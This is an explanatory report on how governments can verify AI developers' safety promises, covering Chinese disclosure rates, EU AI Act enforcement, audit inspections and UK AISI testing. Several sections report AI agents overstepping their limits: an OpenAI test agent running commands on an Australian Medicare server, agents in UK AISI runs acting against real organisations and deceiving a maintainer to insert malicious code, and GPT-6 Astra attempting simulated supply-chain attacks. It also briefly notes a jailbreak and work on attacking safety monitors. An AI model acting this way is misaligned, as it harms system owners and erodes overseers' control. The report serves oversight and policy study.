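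A close reading can also reveal things that a developer does not advertise. DeepSeek's technical papers include a figure showing that attackers could jailbreak its model up to three times as often as equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to the China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. This figure is easier to believe than a flattering one because DeepSeek had little reason to make its model look worse. DeepSeek also claimed that a "risk control system" had solved the problem. The China Media Project tested the model on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, and easily got instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax.

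### A count of 857 Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. They released 857 models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch, The Indian Express reported. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with statements too general to count.

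Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, recorded when each became public, and searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted any figure or substantive finding about a named model's harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety. DeepSeek makes a general statement of this kind in a public document, which says that it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming.

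The researchers also counted each size and version of a company's model separately, which lowers the overall percentage. If a developer releases a model in ten sizes and publishes results only for the largest, it scores one out of ten, even if it tested all ten. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages because companies divide and name their versions differently.

The count also starts too early to check whether firms kept their promises. The Chinese firms made their commitments in December 2024, so a model released in 2022 without a safety result could not have broken them. A government would need to recount from the date each firm signed.

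SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches, but they have also released smaller models, and a count by the same rules might give them a low percentage too. Another finding was that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. That finding depends less than a percentage does on how companies divide their releases.

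A missing result proves a breach only if the developer promised to publish that result. It is almost no evidence of whether the developer kept a promise to test, because firms publish so few results. Suppose the nine firms tested 428 of the 857 models. The 31 published results all belong to tested models, which leaves 397 tested models and 429 untested ones without a result. If an official picks one of these 826 models at random, the chance that nobody tested it is 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a model picked from all 857.

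The Chinese signatories promised to test before release, but even a published result may not show whether a firm did so. For 22 of the 31 models, the results appeared after launch. The firms may have run the tests beforehand and written them up later, or run them only after customers had the model. An official can tell which only if the document gives the test dates.

### Grades for American and Chinese companies

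FLI's December 2025 index compares companies from the two countries. A panel of independent experts graded eight of them on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first, just ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no company reached a B. Asia Financial reports that the three Chinese companies all got grades in the D range, with Alibaba Cloud lowest at D-minus. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud failed on safety frameworks. All eight companies did very poorly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

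The panel also thought the Chinese companies had stronger baseline accountability than Western companies on some indicators, because Beijing requires them to label AI-generated content and report incidents.

These grades are useful for deciding which companies to worry about, but the panel judged whether a company's practices were good enough, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promises very little and does all of it would get a poor grade. A company with an impressive framework could ignore it internally and still get a decent grade, as long as nobody outside found out.

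### What Chinese companies tell their own government

On 14 September 2026 China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, drafted by National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes cybersecurity standards under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 warns that models may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. It asks developers to validate safety during training. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework is guidance and gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to keep watching a model's training.

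The binding rules are in other texts, mainly the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. They apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Some of these companies must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. A national standard on basic safety requirements for such services took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), with a warning that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

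These duties produce evidence that a foreign government does not see. Officials in Beijing may have a security assessment for some of the 813 models for which SemiAnalysis found nothing. A company could therefore be fairly open with its own regulator while appearing to the Australian or British government to have disclosed nothing.

The files might not cover what a foreign government most wants to know, though. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users. They do not require a developer to assess the risks from a frontier model's capabilities, so a complete file might contain nothing about whether the model can break into a network.

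The duties on service providers might also not apply to the release of open weights. Zhao points out that publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. In the 2025 edition of its framework, TC260 acknowledged that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but it proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from such models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this remedy unsatisfying.

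### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

The Australian government had the opposite experience in September 2026, when a foreign developer told it about a serious incident it had not noticed. On 23 November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that show how it was told. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline.

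On 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models had to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, which the government agency Services Australia runs.

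The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The information the agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

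OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which led the company to review past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company e-mailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
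| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the e-mail in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
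| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI's review accounts for the first 54 days of the delay, and its decision about when to write accounts for the next 29. The government was partly responsible for the last nine days before the prime minister's office heard, although a message to a more senior official would probably have reached the office sooner. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the e-mail. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

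Even after the e-mail, the government depended on OpenAI to explain what had happened. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said that until the technical briefing, officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had been doing.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited to contact anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it should inform people even when it knows only some of them. Information Age reported that he also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail.

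Australia was better placed to detect this breach than most governments would be to detect a broken commitment abroad. The agent entered a server that the government ran, so the government had any traces it left there. Albanese ordered an investigation into why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If an agent had instead escaped its controls inside OpenAI's network, Australia would have had no server of its own to examine.

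The known extent of the problem also grew after the first announcement. In September Albanese named three other websites that OpenAI's agents might have contacted, and Marles said those contacts appeared normal. By the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents.

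Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI was still reviewing tests back to November 2025 and was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data. This is a serious effort, but Australia has no way of checking what OpenAI missed. It also can't check the statement by Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, that his company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

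### Australia's proposed duty to report

Australian law gave the government little to use against OpenAI. In December 2025 the government had abandoned a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, and it gave its new AI Safety Institute no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. HeadTopics reported that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the weaknesses in the country's safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

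On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. A government review of the Medicare breach recommended that the reporting duty also cover misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by an AI system that its developer or user did not intend.

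*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists unresolved questions, including which companies the duty would cover, what counts as an incident and what "rapidly" means. The government plans to introduce the standards to parliament in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

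The Medicare dates allow an estimate of how much a reporting deadline would speed up notice. Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill* describes a 2024 Australian bill that gave businesses 72 hours to report a ransomware payment. If the same deadline had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, its notice would have been due on 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. That would have saved 26 days, but it would not have shortened the first 54, because a company cannot report what it has not found. Parliament could set the deadline to run from when a company ought to have known, but the regulator would then need the company's internal records to prove that date.

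More generally, a government learns of an incident in time only if the developer finds it, decides to tell and tells soon enough:

chance of learning in time = chance of finding × chance of telling once found × chance of telling in time

If these chances are 60, 80 and 50 per cent, the government learns of 24 per cent of incidents in time. A perfectly effective reporting duty would raise the second and third chances to 100 per cent, so the government would learn of 60 per cent in time. It still could not tell a developer that had no incidents from one that had failed to find them.

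A legal duty to report incidents by a deadline would make concealment riskier. At present, a company that finds an incident and doesn't report it may have broken no rule. Under such a duty, an internal e-mail showing when the company knew would be enough to prove a breach, whether the e-mail came from a whistleblower, a court case or another government.

Heavy penalties, however, could lead companies to search less for incidents. A developer that never reviews its old test runs will find few to report. The parliamentary committee that questioned Kwon tried to deal with this in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The committee recommended that regulators should not be able to penalise a company using what it has to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, although they could still investigate independently. That protection would make reporting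 safer for the company, but it could also make a breach harder to punish when the company's own report is the main evidence.

The committee also wants evaluators inside the laboratories, with access like an employee's. These evaluators might find incidents that a company had missed or not looked for. For laboratories that train their models abroad, it suggests relying on the network of national AI safety institutes, so Australia would often depend on another government's inspectors.

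None of this would help much with an agent built on downloaded weights. OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach because the agent was part of OpenAI's own test and the company had kept the records. If someone outside Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on a rented server and the model broke into the same portal, Z.ai would have no records to search and therefore nothing to report.

The government would also have to make a foreign company obey. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, but a less willing company could stop serving Australian customers rather than comply. The European Union, whose regulators can already demand documents from foreign developers, has more leverage because it can deny them access to a much larger market.

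## Using market access to compel documents and inspection

A state with a market that companies want can tell a foreign developer to hand over its test records or stop selling there. The European Union, for example, cannot send officials into a laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing, but it can decide who sells to its roughly 450 million residents. A state can also press the businesses between the developer and its customers, such as app stores and cloud companies, which usually have local offices. In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content after DeepSeek failed to withdraw the app or make it comply with EU law.

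### When the threat works

A developer that receives such a demand has to compare the cost of answering with the cost of refusing. Answering may expose trade secrets or get the company into trouble with its own government. Refusing may bring a fine or the loss of the market. If the company cares only about money, it will answer when

cost of answering < (chance of having to pay the fine × fine) + (chance of losing the market × profit from that market)

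The same law can be a serious threat to one company and a minor one to another, as two invented examples show. Suppose one developer expects a €600 million fine for refusing to answer, with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay it. It also sees a 10 per cent chance of losing a market worth €1 billion in profit. Refusing costs it €400 million on average, so it will probably answer. Another developer gives its weights away and earns only €5 million in the same market. It expects a €15 million fine, with only a 10 per cent chance that anyone could make it pay, and sees a 50 per cent chance of losing the market. Refusing costs it €4 million on average, and a modest risk of prosecution at home for answering would outweigh that.

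A government can collect a fine more easily from a company with a local office. For example, the French privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it, and courts rarely help collect another state's regulatory fines.

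The developer's home government may also forbid it to hand over the requested documents. Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether a foreign AI regulator counts as such a body, but a cautious company would ask the Chinese government before sending its test logs to an EU regulator.

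### What the EU can demand

*Article 2* of the EU's AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the Act to any company (a "provider") that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If a model poses "systemic risk", which mostly means it is among the most capable, its provider must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from cyberattacks and report serious incidents. These duties overlap with what companies promised at Seoul, so a company that skips its promised tests may also be breaking EU law.

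A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Under the 2024 text of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and keeps a copy for ten years. It must give that copy on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For models with systemic risk, the documentation includes test methods and results, so some evidence that would otherwise be abroad must be available in the EU. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the AI Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. However, the representative may know little beyond what the provider has chosen to show it.

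This duty does not apply to models with openly licensed, published weights unless they pose systemic risk. The 2024 Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters active at each step, times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives

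6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the threshold. The provider of an open-weight model that size would not need a representative unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk, which it can do for models below the threshold.

In the European Commission's published text, *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company remains responsible even if its lawyers write the answer.

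Those fines can help with the vague promises described earlier. The Commission would struggle to show that a company had failed to manage risk "as appropriate", but it can ask on what date the company finished testing a particular model for hacking ability, and who ran the tests. The answer is a specific statement that a leaked e-mail or a former employee could contradict, and giving a false one is itself an offence. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has also opened a whistleblower tool. This might bring in that kind of evidence.

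If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. It can also evaluate it to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out the access the Commission may demand, which can include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, after checking whether they have had contracts with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.

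These powers would fix several problems with testing through a public API. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, so the AI Office could insist on a version without filters. It can require the provider to switch off logging, which would make it much harder for the company to see the questions. It can also inspect and change the running model's internal state. Researchers have used such methods to reduce evaluation awareness, by finding and suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

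Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give officials no power to search an office, even one inside the EU, although the Commission has that power in competition cases. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to specify what it wants, and the provider's staff find the records and send them. A company could hide a failed test by leaving it out, and the Commission would need other evidence to know it was missing.

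Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. A company may also offer to take steps against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding, so the company could no longer change it at will.

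None of these measures can bring back published weights. If the Commission ordered Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3, Z.ai and European hosting sites could delete their copies, but not those people had already downloaded.

Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to provide documents or access to the model carries the same maximum. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of it. The maximum fine is therefore proportionally higher for a small Chinese laboratory than for OpenAI, although the Commission would still have to collect it.

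The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. A request for documents or for access to the model restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. This gives it time to act on evidence that surfaces long after a model's release.

### The gap before release

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This is a serious problem for verification because promises to test a model before release, or not to develop it at all, apply to this period.

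The problem has already come up in the EU's first enforcement effort. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

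A defender of the companies could say that the agents were running in tests, and that the Act doesn't cover tests before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that this exclusion no longer applied if the model was already on the market when the test took place. It could also reply that, even if the test is excluded, the incident may show that the company assessed the model's risks badly, which matters once the model is on the market. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources described a version of the second argument.

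The exclusion also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Agents that escaped by accident and broke into real servers do not fit that definition very well. The second reply seems stronger, though it would still leave out a dangerous model that a company never sold or used in the EU.

### What the Commission has done so far

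Before August 2026, the Commission depended on what companies offered. OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, but Anthropic had not given the Commission access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The AI Office's powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their providers took effect on 2 August (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

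The office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and how companies monitor models on the market.

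Mätzler notes that the office called the document a "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a false reply. A company probably can't ignore this request, because Article 101 lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine. A company that wanted to delay might still argue that the label makes a reply optional.

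Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not named them, and the requests appear to be its only public action involving Chinese providers under the Act. As Arab48 points out, receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law. If a Chinese company sent complete test records, that would show the Chinese government was willing to allow it, at least for that company.

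The Commission also wants to rely less on what companies tell it. It is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself and is discussing this with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Heise report summarised in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It needs secure storage before it can sensibly ask for model weights, since an extra copy in Brussels could be stolen.

By November companies had answered the first requests, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, how many had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said both companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of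 some cases from the press.

She also said that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission can fine a company for withholding a record, but that power does not help if the record was never made. Australia had the same problem with the Medicare breach.

Newsit, again citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the two companies' answers. It has used only its mildest power, and it is too early to know how much it will learn by using the stronger ones.

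### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In 2025, national regulators used market access against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in cases about privacy and consumer law. None of them tested whether DeepSeek's models could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or checked whether DeepSeek had tested for this itself.

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek to ask what data it collected, where the data came from, whether it kept the data on servers in China and what it used to train its models. The Garante gave the company 20 days to reply. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, and EU law required it to have a legal basis for collecting the data and to explain how it used the data.

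DeepSeek quickly replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called this answer completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. People who had installed it could keep using it, and anyone in Italy could still download the model weights.

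The Garante asked DeepSeek good questions about how it handled Italians' data, but DeepSeek did not answer them in its reply. Its refusal justified the order but left the Garante with no information about the company's servers. A regulator investigating secret safety tests could likewise end up with a block in place and no test logs.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, had more success with a narrower question. In June 2025 it opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that the model could produce false information. The commitment at issue was a legal duty to consumers, and officials could check it by opening the app and reading the screen. They judged that the warnings were not clear or immediate enough. DeepSeek offered to make them more prominent and easier to understand, and in January 2026 the AGCM made those commitments binding and closed the case without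 finding an infringement.

DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy, but it was now making promises to another Italian authority, the AGCM. It had less reason to refuse this time, because rewriting a warning takes little work and exposes no secrets. The AGCM can also check from Rome whether DeepSeek keeps these promises.

South Korea investigated DeepSeek's handling of data in the most depth. DeepSeek launched its service there in January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English but not Korean. Korean law required the company to tell users about transfers of their data abroad and to have a legal basis for them, usually consent. At the end of January, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent DeepSeek questions and began its own technical analysis of the service. The commission found that the service was sending traffic to ByteDance, the Chinese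 owner of TikTok.

DeepSeek appointed a representative in South Korea and admitted that it had partly neglected the country's privacy law. On 15 February it suspended new downloads of the app there while the PIPC continued its inspection. In April the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without getting users' consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. The PIPC also found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user interface, and that it had stopped sending prompts there on 10 April. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April with a new privacy policy.

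The PIPC got further than the Garante partly because DeepSeek decided to cooperate, but the PIPC also had its own evidence. Data leaving a phone in Seoul passes through equipment that an investigator there can monitor, so DeepSeek could not easily deny the transfers. The PIPC also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine. It was much less able to check this, because an investigator in Seoul cannot see whether a file on a server in China has been deleted. Most promises about testing and security are similarly hard to check from abroad.

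### How American inspectors reached Chinese auditors

The best example of market access producing a real inspection of process comes from outside AI. A company that sells shares in the United States needs an auditor to check its accounts. Since 2002, American law has required those auditors, including foreign ones, to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and submit to its inspections. The inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and found. This is the same kind of evidence that a government would want from an AI developer's test logs.

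China refused to let the inspectors in for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In December 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the large accounting networks for withholding papers, and the firms replied that Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers over. An administrative judge ordered a six-month suspension for the "Big Four" affiliates in 2014, but they settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. A 2013 agreement on sharing documents in enforcement cases did not open the firms to regular inspection. In 2020 a revised Chinese securities law expressly barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China.

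That same year Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) of sales. In December 2020 the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put roughly 200 listed companies at risk of a trading ban.

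On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The agreement allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, to see complete working papers and to interview the staff. More than 30 PCAOB employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access.

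The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board published the results in May 2023. Its inspectors had reviewed four audits each at KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They found serious deficiencies in all four at KPMG Huazhen and three at PwC Hong Kong, meaning that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts. The accounts themselves were not necessarily wrong.

Across all the firms it inspected in 2022, the PCAOB found deficiencies this serious in about 40 per cent of audits. If that had also been the true rate at the two Chinese firms, and the audits were independent, the chance of finding at least seven deficient audits out of eight would be

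8 × 0.4^7 × 0.6 + 0.4^8 ≈ 0.0085

or slightly under 1 per cent. The comparison is rough, because inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits and firms often do badly in their first inspection. But the finished audit opinions had given investors little sign of these problems. The inspectors found them only by reading the papers behind the opinions.

The threat of delisting was effective partly because it followed a fixed timetable. Once the PCAOB had reported three years without access, the SEC had to ban trading. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022. The European Commission, by contrast, can choose whether to restrict an AI model, so a developer may reasonably hope that the Commission will not do so, especially when the developer's own government is threatening trade retaliation.

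Despite the threat, the PCAOB still needed China's consent to inspect. Regulators had pressed the audit firms for years, but Chinese law forbade the firms to give full access. The inspectors got in when the Chinese government decided that its companies' access to American investors mattered more than keeping the audit papers secret. Two weeks before China agreed to inspections, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The government could therefore allow inspections while taking some of its most sensitive companies out of the PCAOB's reach.

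A similar bargain over AI would be harder to reach. A Chinese company that leaves the New York exchange loses access to the investors there, but a developer that leaves the EU can still publish its weights for Europeans to download. Beijing would also have to let foreigners examine technology that it regards as strategic, rather than the accounts of consumer companies. The PCAOB's inspectors could check the working papers against detailed auditing standards, while an inspector at DeepSeek would first have to work out what "realistic safety risk baselines" required.

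## Access that the developer grants by agreement

UK AISI tests American companies' models before release without threatening their access to a market. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. It also lists a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are American, and Google DeepMind has its head office in London but an American parent company.

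### What an invited tester can see

An invited tester can examine a model before its release, while the company can still withhold it. UK AISI had started testing models before release by February 2024. Later that year it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart, and in 2025 it tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

Developers also let the institute switch off their filters, which a tester using the public API cannot do.

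In July 2026 UK AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch for dangerous behaviour by their own models. Attacking these monitors comes closer to checking a process commitment than testing a model does. Two months later, the White House Accord made companies' own monitoring its first layer of oversight, so a tester who has got past a monitor has some evidence of how reliable that layer is.

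A government could learn even more from access to staff and logs. Engineers know which version the company plans to ship, and dated logs can show whether the company ran its own tests before release. But nothing in UK AISI's list of its published work up to 26 October 2026 looks like an audit of a developer's test logs.

### The runs of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with the developers' filters off and internet access enabled. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project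 by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

These rates are a poor guide to what either model would do elsewhere. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside its limits, although agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it is still unsure how far they believed the people they contacted were fictional.

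The British government was in a much better position than Australia was after the Medicare breach, because UK AISI had run the agents itself. It could stop them within about an hour of finding the problem and then review the records of all 122 runs, without waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI to explain what had happened.

The incident also shows a risk of this kind of access. The agents had been acting outside their limits since 25 July, and the institute noticed only through its general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the tests as they ran. A developer that shares a model without its filters has to trust the recipient's security, and the incident gives developers a reason to ask about that security.

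### GPT-6 Astra before release

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026. This time the institute simulated everything, including the outside world, and again had OpenAI's filters switched off. Without being asked, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (one that targets software other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

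OpenAI's figures gave the opposite impression. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of the launch by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. Both sets of results can be right, since a model may stay within limits in one kind of task and exceed them in another. Socket notes that OpenAI described independent findings of simulated supply-chain attacks in the system card but left them out of the launch announcement. An official who had read only the announcement would therefore have thought Astra clearly better behaved than Sol.

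The Astra result is relevant to the promise to hold back a dangerous model because it concerns both what the model can do and what it does without being asked. The test also confirms that OpenAI let an outsider examine the model before release. It doesn't show whether OpenAI ran its own tests properly, guards its weights, or reports its incidents.

The test also provides little evidence about product commitments, because customers get Astra with its filters on. The accord's clause on unintended hacking closely matches what the agents did in July and in the Astra simulation, but it relies on the companies' internal controls, some of which the testers had turned off.

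### Terms that decide what access is worth

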